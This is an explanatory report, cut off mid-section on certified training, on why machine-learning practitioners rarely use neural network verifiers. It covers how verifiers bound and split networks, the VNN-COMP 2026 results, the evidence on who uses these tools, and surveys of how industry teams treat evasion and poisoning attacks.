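# Why machine-learning practitioners rarely use formal verification tools, and what raises their use

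## What does a neural network verifier do?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated region. Verifiers come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that checks systems against mathematical statements of what they should do. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, count more than a dozen verifiers. Few people who train networks for a living use one, partly because of what a verifier takes as input and what it returns.

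A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as pixel values, and returns numbers, such as one score per category. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and reading the finished weights rarely shows what the function does.

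*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes two tiny networks, each with two inputs and three hidden neurons. The weights of one are all 1, 0 or −1, and a reader can work out from them that it returns the larger input. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it also seems to return the larger input, with a small error. But at (−1, −1), where the larger input is −1, all three hidden neurons output zero and the network returns 0.07, a failure that the first three tests did not reveal.

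### The verification problem

A test runs the network on one chosen input. A verifier works on a statement about a whole region of inputs, and the statement has two parts: a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. If f is the function that the network computes, the verification problem is to decide whether the following is true:

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

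An input that satisfies P but whose output breaks Q is a counterexample. The user supplies the network and the property, usually as files in the standard ONNX and VNN-LIB formats, and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem instance as these three things.

ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, provides an example of P and Q. Its network takes five measurements of a nearby aircraft (distance, angles, speeds) and returns one of five pieces of advice to the pilot. In one of the properties its engineers wrote, P is that the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and Q is that the advice is not "clear of conflict".

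Most networks do not come with a statement like that. As Bollig points out, writing down mathematically when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need a network. What people can write down is that small changes to a picture should leave the answer alone. This property is local robustness, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe it as the most widely studied of all. Take one input x₀ that the network puts in its correct class c, and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

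for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, the highest-scoring class in f(x) is c.

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the condition lets every pixel change by up to ε at the same time. Other distance measures can be used. The property covers only one picture and its close neighbours, so checking a hundred pictures means solving a separate verification problem for each.

Testing cannot cover every altered version of even a small picture. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, so even if each one could only go up or down by exactly ε, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ altered pictures, or about 10²³⁶. Testers can do better than searching at random by following the network's gradient towards a wrong answer, and these searches often succeed. But when one fails, a counterexample may still exist, and ruling that out takes a proof.

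### A worked example

The smallest useful example has one input, x, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)

y = h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is that y is at most 0.6 for every such x.

The crudest method calculates a range for each value in the network, one layer at a time. Since x lies in [0, 1], so does h₁. The quantity x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₂ lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁ gives a lower bound on y of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and subtracting the smallest h₂ from the largest h₁ gives an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1. The upper bound is above 0.6, so it doesn't prove the property. It isn't a counterexample either, because no input produces y = 1. That would require x to be 1 (for h₁ to be 1) and also no greater than 0.5 (for h₂ to be 0). The result at this stage is therefore "unknown".

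The verifier now splits the region at x = 0.5. On the left half, h₁ lies in [0, 0.5] and h₂ is always 0, so y lies in [0, 0.5] and the property holds. On the right half, h₁ lies in [0.5, 1] and h₂ lies in [0, 0.5], so the computed range for y is [0, 1], which is still too loose to prove the property.

The verifier can prove the property on the right half by keeping y as a formula in x. When x is at least 0.5, each ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so h₁ = x and h₂ = x − 0.5, and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 exactly. The property holds on both halves, so it holds on the whole region.

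Suppose the property had been that y is at most 0.4. At x = 0.5, the network gives h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0 and y = 0.5, so this input is a counterexample and the verdict is "violated". Anyone can check this by running the network once at that input, without trusting the verifier.

### Bounds, splits and verdicts

Real verifiers do much the same on networks with thousands or millions of weights. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed. Its interval form takes very little computation. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. As in the example, intervals lose the connection between h₁ and h₂, which both depend on x, and the resulting imprecision compounds from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this effect by replacing a finer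 method with intervals in part of their computation. On a network with two layers of 256 neurons, the limits hardly changed. With four layers they shifted by up to 5.64, and with six by up to 792, which left them correct but too loose to be useful.

The finer method keeps formulas, as on the right half of the example. The difficulty is a ReLU whose input z can be negative or positive, since no single straight line describes it. The remedy is to trap it between two lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

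αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example z is x − 0.5. With α = 1 the lower line gives h₂ ≥ x − 0.5, hence y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 over the whole of [0, 1], and the proof needs no split at all. With α = 0 it gives only y ≤ x, which can be as large as 1. Any α from 0.8 upwards proves the limit of 0.6. A great deal depends on such slopes, and a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts them automatically by gradient steps much like those that train a network.

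When the limits remain too loose, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one again, a method called branch and bound. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), a verifier can split either the input region or the behaviour of a neuron, assuming in one case that a ReLU's input is positive and in the other that it is negative. In the example, splitting the input at x = 0.5 is the same as splitting on h₂, because h₂ switches on at that point. The property holds if every case passes, and a counterexample in any case refutes it.

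Dividing the input region does not always lead to an answer. In the example, if the verifier used intervals alone, a piece of the right half with width w would give an upper limit of 0.5 + w. The verifier could then prove y ≤ 0.6 with pieces no wider than 0.1, but it could never prove y ≤ 0.5, which is also true, however small the pieces. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a working verifier called VERAPAK. The verifier can repeatedly return "unknown" for a region on the boundary between two answers, and a naive program will keep dividing that region forever.

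Splitting a ReLU network into cases by neuron terminates because the network has finitely many neurons with two states each, and it becomes a linear formula once every state is fixed. However, the number of cases can double with every neuron. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that any verifier guaranteed to give a definite answer must have a running time that is exponential in the worst case.

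A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the property is false. Bound propagation is sound because its limits can be too wide but never too narrow. A verifier is complete if it always reaches a definite verdict given enough time. A single pass of bound propagation is incomplete, as the first attempt at the example showed, but adding branch and bound over the neurons can make it complete.

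In practice, a verifier may run out of time before it reaches an answer. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of work. The tool first searches for a counterexample with gradient steps, because finding one makes the later steps unnecessary. If the search fails, it makes one pass of bound propagation. It starts branch and bound only if that pass is inconclusive, and continues until it has an answer or the time limit expires.

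A verifier reports that the property holds, that it is violated (with a counterexample), or that the result is unknown. α,β-CROWN calls these results "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". VNN-COMP uses "unsat" when the property holds and "sat" when it is violated, because its property file describes a counterexample and "unsat" means that none exists. An "unknown" result is not evidence against the network. The property may be true but the bounds too loose to prove it, or it may be false and the counterexample not yet found.

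### Network verifiers and deductive verification

"Formal verification" more often refers to proving things about program code than about neural networks. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) defines deductive verification as proving that an implementation conforms to its formal specification, and distinguishes two kinds of tool. With a proof assistant, such as Rocq, Isabelle or Lean, a person builds the proof interactively and the machine checks it. People also use proof assistants for pure mathematics. With an automated deductive verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, a person annotates the program and the tool looks for the proof.

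*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) includes a small Dafny program that shows what the annotations look like. The program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The programmer specifies the required result, n(n + 1)/2, and a loop invariant, which is a fact that stays true after every round. In this program, the invariant is that the running total matches the same formula for the numbers added so far. Dafny can reject a correct program if it lacks a strong enough invariant.

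The user of a network verifier doesn't have to explain loops or construct a proof, and supplies only a network, a property and a time limit. This affects how far studies of deductive verification apply to machine learning. Brugger and colleagues interviewed 30 people, most of them researchers experienced in deductive verification, and one major complaint was the work of maintaining proofs as the software changes. Someone who retrains a network has to run the verifier again, which may take hours of computing, but has no written proof to repair. However, users of both kinds of tool have trouble deciding what to specify.

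Work by Davis and colleagues uses both kinds of tool. VERAPAK is a network verifier written in Python. To make sure that its algorithm for dividing regions into smaller ones never loses a piece and always stops, they modelled the algorithm in Dafny and proved both properties there. VERAPAK's own results are about a trained network, while the Dafny proof is about the algorithm and would be the same whatever network VERAPAK was examining. *TorchLean* (2026) brings the two kinds of tool closer together by defining both networks and bound propagation inside Lean, so that every accepted result refers to the same definition of the network.

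### The machine-learning practitioner

In this report, a machine-learning practitioner is someone who trains, evaluates or deploys models at work and is not a specialist in verification. Practitioners mostly use Python libraries. In JetBrains' *Python Developers Survey 2024 Results*, 38% of respondents trained models or generated predictions with them. Of these, 68% used scikit-learn, 66% PyTorch and 49% TensorFlow. Scikit-learn is mainly for models other than neural networks, such as decision trees, and a neural network verifier does not apply to those.

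PyTorch's *Quickstart* (2021), a tutorial for beginners, is a reasonably representative small example of the usual workflow. The reader downloads small pictures of clothing, defines a ReLU network that sorts them into ten classes, and trains it in five passes over 60,000 examples. After each pass, the code measures accuracy on a separate test set. In the printed run, accuracy rises from 44.0% to 64.9%. The reader then saves the weights and uses the model to label a picture of an ankle boot. The reader never states a condition that all inputs of some kind must meet.

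Professional projects have more stages, but they check the model in a similar way. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into seven phases, from understanding the problem and collecting data through training to evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Evaluation here means measuring performance on data that the model did not see in training. The interviews behind *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) suggest that most practitioners evaluate models this way, with a metric such as accuracy, because that is how they learned to do it. One interviewee remarked that before deployment you cannot really know how a model will perform, but "at least you can guess". Some teams do not find out afterwards either, since Kalinowski and colleagues' survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries found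 that many models in production have no monitoring at all.

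## How capable are the tools, and who uses them?

The leading verifiers now solve most of the problems in VNN-COMP, a competition that verification researchers have held every year since 2020. The competition measures how many problems each tool can solve within a time limit, and it provides the best evidence on whether practitioners ignore verifiers because the tools do not work well enough. There is much less evidence about who uses the tools outside the competition.

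### How the competition works

Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related problem instances. A benchmark might contain one image classifier and 100 pictures, with a local robustness property for each picture. The proposer sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits in one benchmark may total at most six hours. In 2026 a verifier had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance and 20 seconds for each instance in a text-classification benchmark. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the thirteen tools in 2026 used a machine with a single 24 GB graphics processor, which many teams that train networks can afford.

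A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample, and loses 150 points for a wrong one. It gets no points for "unknown", a crash or a timeout. One wrong verdict cancels fifteen correct ones, so an unsure tool does better to answer "unknown" than to guess. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, solved 963 of the 1,080 text-classification instances in 2026, but 86 penalties reduced its total to −3,270 points and it scored zero on that benchmark. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, then add up each tool's scores across benchmarks. The regular track, the main part of the 2026 competition, had 24 benchmarks and a maximum score of 2,400.

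The developers have some influence over the test. They choose the settings for their own tools, although in 2025 they had to do so before the final test sets became public, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). They also vote on the benchmarks. Those that at least half of the participants vote for enter the regular track, and the rest go into an extended track with its own scores.

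### The 2026 results

Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in 2026, compared with seven ranked tools the year before. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the regular track:

| Tool | Developer | Score (maximum 2,400) | Instances solved (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
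| PyRAT | CEA-List, France | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| Bright | University of Kent | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| n2v | Vanderbilt University | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| ACT | University of New South Wales | 650.3 | 1,558 |
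| nnenum | Stony Brook University | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 450.8 | 559 |
| Agate | An unaffiliated developer | 0 | 254 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of all instances, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The text-classification benchmark raises this figure, since it supplies almost a third of the instances and its networks have only about 4,000 parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts). Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN still solved 91%. An AI coding agent directed by two researchers wrote Vibecheck, which came a close second.

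The tools have also become much faster. When the engineers behind ACAS Xu first checked their properties, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 of these instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

### Which networks are within reach

The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG-16 benchmark. Some of those properties let all 150,528 input values change, but others let only one pixel change, which leaves a far smaller region to cover.

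The number of inputs that can vary seems to affect difficulty more than the number of parameters, which is a poor guide. On the six benchmarks whose networks have six inputs or fewer, α,β-CROWN solved 390 of 391 instances, even though some of these networks have more than 60 million parameters. Of the 209 instances it failed on across the whole track, 190 belong to five image-classification benchmarks, in which hundreds or thousands of pixel values change at once.

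The type of network also matters. One of those five benchmarks uses vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on attention, the central mechanism in language models. To make verification feasible, the designers cut the networks down to two or three layers, with only about 70,000 parameters, and replaced a standard component. α,β-CROWN still solved only 123 of the 200 instances. ACT reported that the property held in all 200, but the designers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples, so few cases remained that could show ACT was wrong.

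These failure rates are higher than a user would see on randomly chosen pictures, since designers often remove the cases that simple methods can settle. Kaulen, who also helps organise the competition, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture. It timed out on 5% of the 60,000 tasks. However, he had used certified training to make these networks easier to verify, and the most accurate one classified only 85% of its pictures correctly.

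A proof can also cover only a very small range of inputs. In a benchmark for indoor robots, tools must check that a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. The winning tool solved 99 of these 100 instances, but a robot's camera will move much further in use.

The competition's regular track does not test verifiers on large language models. Its text-classification benchmark includes detecting when a chatbot user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies them. The verifier examines only the small network, so the proof does not cover the language model. The competition's object detector is also a reduced version, with a much smaller network replacing the original's main part. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest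 version of NNV and lists attention and autoregressive models, which generate their output one piece at a time, among the things it cannot yet handle.

NNV covers some models that the competition leaves out, including networks for graphs and short videos. In one demonstration close to ordinary business use, Tumlin and colleagues tested two small networks that make predictions from census records. For 87% to 89% of the records, they proved that changing only a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, does not change the prediction. Each proof took less than a second. When they also let the other attributes shift by the largest amount they tried, the share fell to between 22% and 27%.

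For networks too large for a proof, NNV offers a statistical guarantee. It runs the network on 9,230 sampled inputs per property and estimates a range for the outputs. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of new inputs drawn in the same way will produce outputs in that range. The remaining inputs may include a counterexample, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

### A winning tool and a usable one

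Verification methods work for networks with few inputs and for many image classifiers of moderate size, but an outsider who runs a competition entry may not get the same results. α,β-CROWN's developers publish their competition version separately and ask people to use the main version for anything other than reproducing the scores. NNV's team adapts its method to each benchmark. Bright accepts only two families of ReLU network, and its developers describe it as still under development. NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, run it on every benchmark without tuning.

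Benchmark proposers also adapt their networks to what verifiers can handle. One benchmark comes from database research, where a system may use a tree of small networks in which the first selects which of the others to run. Verifiers could not handle this selection step, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the tree. A practitioner with a model already in production would be reluctant to make such a change.

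SuperSimple gives a rough idea of what someone without specialist knowledge could achieve. Kaulen kept it deliberately minimal. It searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and never splits a problem into cases. It solved 46% of the instances, but 1,007 of its 1,551 results were counterexamples, which a practitioner could look for with an ordinary adversarial attack. The other 544 were proofs, about a quarter as many as the winner produced.

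The easiest tools to use have not always been the most powerful. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, sells a verification library with documentation and support. Tumlin and colleagues compared the library's 2025 version with their own tool, NNV, on 40 ACAS Xu instances. The MathWorks library found four counterexamples but proved none of the instances, because it had only interval bounds for this kind of property. NNV proved 19 of the 40 with one of its faster methods. Both tools proved every local robustness property tested on a small image classifier, for which the MathWorks library had a more precise method.

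This gap has since narrowed. Since its first release of 2026, MathWorks has offered an interface that lets MATLAB users run α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier, on PyTorch and ONNX models from MATLAB. The company's documentation page *AI Verification* lists the interface alongside functions for finding adversarial examples, detecting unusual inputs and checking compliance with industry standards. It is too early to tell whether many engineers will use it.

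### Counting the users

Two searches found no survey that asked machine-learning practitioners whether they run a verifier, though one may exist. For now, there is no percentage to quote, and the claim that few practitioners use verifiers is an inference from indirect evidence.

The closest study, by Brugger and colleagues, is on deductive verification. They approached 56 people, mostly through professional contacts, and 17 of the 30 who took part help to develop the tools they use. The study doesn't show what share of programmers verify their code, because it included only people who already do. It suggests that in a small field the users and the developers are often the same people, and network verification is a younger field than deductive verification.

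Download counts don't help much in measuring how many people use these tools. α,β-CROWN computes bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. DepScope, which tracks software packages, recorded 108 downloads of the library a week from PyPI, the index from which most Python users install packages. But the last release there dates from September 2022 (PyPI, 2022), so anyone who wants the current version has to get it elsewhere. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* also warns that such counts are highly inaccurate, partly because computers keep copies of packages they have already downloaded.

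Activity on GitHub, where the developers publish their code, suggests modest but growing interest in α,β-CROWN. In April 2024, Ecosyste.ms recorded 202 stars (public bookmarks) and 46 forks (copies made by other users) for the tool. By March 2025, it had 268 stars and 67 forks, according to RepositoryStats' *Verified-Intelligence / alpha-beta-CROWN*. It had won the competition four times in a row by then, but ranked only 295th in stars among 749 projects tagged "neural-networks".

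These figures do not show who uses the tools. A student may star a project and never run it, while a company may run a private copy for years without appearing in the counts. The counts suggest that verifiers are not a standard part of machine-learning work, but they are too imprecise to show whether the tools have a hundred regular users or several thousand. Research output does not measure use either. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa review the peer-reviewed work published between 2020 and mid-2025, but such work is evidence of interest among researchers, who may not have deployed a model.

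### A company built on verification

One would expect companies to sell proofs if practitioners wanted them, and Safe Intelligence, a London company, is an example. Alessio Lomuscio, a professor at Imperial College London, founded it in 2021 based on his research, and it helped pay for the computing in VNN-COMP 2026. It raised about £4 million, which UKTN (2025) dates to February 2025. It was then offering its platform through an early user programme, according to Imperial College London's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*.

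The company's original product is a set of command-line tools and a platform that verify models and make them more robust. Silicon Canals reports that it handles neural networks and decision trees for images and tabular data, and is aimed at finance, robotics, mobility and aviation. A lender, for example, could check that small variations in a loan application do not change the decision. Support for decision trees is useful because many practitioners work with them.

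In 2026 Safe Intelligence added a different kind of product, Spec27, which generates tests for AI applications and agents from a description of how they should behave, according to a company profile accompanying a talk by its employee Cichra in *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF*. Spec27 uses the same access points as an ordinary user and needs no access to the model. A neural network verifier has to read the weights, so Spec27 must be testing these systems without proving anything about the networks inside them. The new product may mean that demand for tests of language-model applications is easier to find than demand for proofs, although the company could also be adding a second market to a healthy first one. The same profile mentions work on image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, more than twice the size of VGG-16, but that method is sound only under certain conditions.

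The investment shows that some people expect a market for verification. An early user programme is evidence that people are trying a tool, but not that they have adopted it. Other companies also sell verification or robustness tools, so one firm's change to its product range is weak evidence about the whole market.

### The users on record

The users who appear in published work differ from a typical machine-learning team. Their networks tend to be small, with few inputs. Each input is usually a physical quantity, and engineers know something about what the output must be. These users also often need to convince someone else that the system is safe. A team that sorts product photographs, by contrast, works with thousands of pixel values that have no individual meaning.

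Aerospace provides the clearest industrial case. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed a benchmark with three networks that estimate how long a component will last from a series of sensor readings. Besides local robustness, its engineers could specify that the estimate must move in a consistent direction when readings shifted and stay within an expected range when the readings stayed within theirs. In 2026, seven of the tools solved all 62 instances. Collins Aerospace cited the need for approval from aviation authorities as one reason for this work. The benchmark came from the company's research division and represents a possible future product, so it does not show that verified networks are in use on aircraft.

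Control engineers, who design the systems that steer vehicles and keep machines stable, form another group. Li and colleagues wrote their α,β-CROWN tutorial for them, for use in autonomous driving, robotics and power systems. A standard way to prove that a controller is stable is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that keeps falling until the system settles. A verifier can prove that it falls in every state within a region, which is a missing step in a proof that engineers using this method already know. These problems can be hard, though. In the competition's Lyapunov benchmark, whose networks have six inputs and about 275 parameters, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and no other tool solved more than nine.

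Power engineers have similar advantages. Researchers at Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed a benchmark in which networks predict how to run an electricity grid. The properties to verify are limits the grid has to stay within anyway, such as the maximum flow along a line and the permitted range of voltages. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances.

Many of the other documented users are research groups trying out verification in a new field. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) studied a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration gets too high. The network takes five inputs, including the current concentration and the patient's temperature. The researchers used the verifier Marabou to check a condition on each dose, and the proof assistant Rocq to show that this condition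 keeps the concentration below the limit over any number of doses. The paper has ten authors from four universities and an industrial laboratory. They trained the network on synthetic data and used a simplified model of the body, and they present the result as a case study and a benchmark for other researchers.

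## Why do most machine-learning teams not ask for proofs?

Engineers who design aircraft systems or power grids can often name a property they need to prove. Most machine-learning practitioners work on other things, and nobody seems to have asked them directly whether they want proofs about their networks. The closest studies are about adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them.

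The most relevant attack here is evasion, in which someone alters an input slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. Such an input is a counterexample to local robustness, so a proof of local robustness rules out every evasion attack within the region it covers. Researchers call a defence with a proof a certified defence. Other attacks need other remedies. For example, a local robustness proof offers little protection against poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data.

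How practitioners treat attacks is good evidence of how much they want robustness proofs, but weaker evidence of how much they want other proofs, such as a proof that a controller keeps a machine within its limits.

### What practitioners do about attacks

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers for an average of 80 minutes each. They found nearly all of them on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and did not mention security when recruiting, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. The participants' projects included sales forecasts, property valuations, product recommendations and transcription. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence.

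Only one participant had tested a model against attacks before release. The others mostly measured how well the model performed on ordinary data. Some also tried awkward inputs by hand, such as very large numbers or complicated sentences, and one offered colleagues "a treat if you can break the model". Informal testing like this can expose ordinary mistakes but is unlikely to find the small, calculated changes that an evasion attack uses. No participant monitored their deployed models for attacks.

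Little in their education or work had introduced them to the subject. Their employers' security training covered passwords and phishing. Those who knew something about attacks had mostly learned it from podcasts, social media or research papers, and they found the papers hard to understand and harder to apply. Three had encountered the topic at university, and each could name a threat but not describe a defence in concrete terms. Better teaching might fill some of these gaps.

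It was also unclear who was responsible for protecting a model. Only one participant's workplace had a dedicated team. Others thought the job fell to security programmers, web developers, the IT department or the company's owner. Security staff were often no help because they rarely worked with the people who built the models.

Many participants said that if they needed a defence, they would look for one in a Python package or on the cloud platform they already used. None of them knew of such a tool, although *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) had listed three toolkits for testing models against attack three years earlier. The participants were unaware of these tools partly because nothing in their usual libraries pointed to them.

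Mink and colleagues warn against generalising from 21 interviews, and freelancers may have less say over security than permanent staff. But Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, had found much the same in larger organisations. At each of 28 organisations, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Most were in fields where one would expect caution, such as cybersecurity, health care, banking and government. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. Twenty-two said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance, although the paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28.

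Only six of the 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem, and all six were large companies or government bodies. When the interviewers asked which attack would harm them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion. One security analyst, whose main worries were phishing and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Ten of the organisations relied on machine-learning services from companies such as Amazon and Google. Customers usually cannot read the weights of the models behind these services, so they cannot run a verifier on them.

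### How likely an attack seems

One explanation for the lack of defences is that practitioners expect few attacks. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. About half (49.6%) thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely, while 17.2% thought it was likely. Although 17.3% reported that someone or something had already got around one of their systems, only five people described an attack on a model. Three of these attacks were evasion, and two of those three were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that the participants doubted anyone had caused on purpose.

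Among participants who explained why they dismissed evasion, the most common reasons were that outsiders could not access the input data (11 replies), that evasion did not apply to their use of the model (10) and that nobody would have a motive (7). Those who took evasion seriously were most often concerned about the model's performance. Six participants said that evasion was relevant but was not a security issue. They might still value robustness as a matter of quality.

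Organisations had more safeguards if they had experienced attacks, expected them, or were more advanced in their use of machine learning. Their size made no significant difference. The safeguards included documentation and incident-response plans, which are much less demanding than a proof, but the pattern suggests that teams respond to threats they consider real.

A later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), found that only 4.1% of participants' systems allowed the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights. The figure was 34.6% for black-box attacks, in which the attacker learns from the model's answers without knowing its weights. Of the participants, 36.5% allowed no outside queries.

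These percentages are probably somewhat low because they are shares of all participants, up to a quarter of whom skipped some of the questions. They also exclude employees and clients, who may have more access than a stranger. Even so, an evasion attack from outside would be difficult against many teams and possible against perhaps a third.

Newer evidence is limited. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023, so the answers may be several years old. Concern about attacks was linked to a background in security but not to one in machine learning, though this contrast is fragile in such a small group. The p-value, the probability of seeing so strong a link by chance, was 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience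 in machine learning, just either side of the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants rated accuracy as the most important technical factor in whether to adopt a defence, which agrees with what Mink and colleagues heard.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports a much larger change. The share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, and 40% now review these tools periodically. About a third still have no process for checking a tool's security before deploying it. Kumar and colleagues' 2020 picture of near-total neglect is therefore out of date. However, the new survey covers AI tools in general, including purchased ones, and the leading worry about generative AI was leaked data. An organisation can assess all its tools without testing any model for robustness, let alone proving anything about it.

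### The case for doing without

A team that never asks for a proof may be making a sensible choice. In their 2023 paper, Grosse and colleagues point out that defenders weigh costs against benefits, and will adopt a defence only if it costs less than the damage from an attack, weighted by the likelihood of that damage. The same reasoning applies to failures that involve no attacker. A proof is worth buying if

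C < p × L,

where C is the full cost of the proof, L is the loss from a failure, and p is the probability of a failure that the proof would prevent and cheaper checks would miss. If p is 1 in 100 and L is £50,000, the team should spend no more than £500, which might pay for one day of an engineer's time. Programmers who are considering a software verifier face the same calculation.

Many projects have little to gain from a proof. If a shop's recommendation system suggests the wrong shoes, the shop loses very little. It is also hard to name anything such a system must never do, apart from things a few lines of ordinary code could prevent. Sirman and colleagues, who built the verified system for dosing vancomycin, acknowledge that training the model, working out what to prove and proving it take considerable time, which limits the approach's appeal to industry where no safety-critical property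 has to hold.

A team can state local robustness for almost any classifier, but the property may not address the failures that the team is worried about. A sales forecast is more likely to go wrong because customers change their habits than because someone has changed its inputs by 1%. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 participants about their most pressing security challenges and labelled each concern by type. Problems with data, such as leaks and the difficulty of sharing it safely, received 52 labels, and ordinary computer security received 35. Attacks on models received 21, of which three were for evasion. Many models are also part of a longer software pipeline, and a proof about one network would leave the rest unchecked. The practitioners interviewed for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) often described whole pipelines, sometimes with several uses of machine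 learning.

Testing takes less time and effort than proof, and it finds many of the same problems. In Ladner and colleagues' report, the developers of the verifier CORA say that verifying a single instance can take several days, which is often hard to justify. Testing leaves some doubt, but a team can accept that if a failure would do little harm.

Finally, many teams now build on large language models, which are far beyond what complete verifiers can handle, so a team whose product is a chatbot cannot get a complete proof about it at any price. In the competition's text benchmark, the verifier checks only a small classifier that works on a language model's output. The proof covers the smallest box that contains the language model's numbers for a set of rewordings of one sentence. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and the proof would not apply to it.

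### The price of provable robustness

To get proofs about an image classifier, a team has to accept lower accuracy. A verifier can run on an ordinary network, but if every pixel may change by a few per cent, it will mostly return counterexamples. The team therefore has to use certified training, which makes the network robust and its robustness easier to prove.

Each step of ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Certified training tries to reduce the worst loss anywhere in a region around each training picture. Nobody can calculate this worst case exactly at a reasonable cost, so the method works with two estimates. An attack finds a bad input and gives a loss that may be too low, L_adv. Interval bound propagation gives a loss that is certainly high enough but may be much too high, L_ver. One of the leading methods,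 MTL-IBP, minimises a mixture of them:

w × L_ver + (1 − w) × L_adv,

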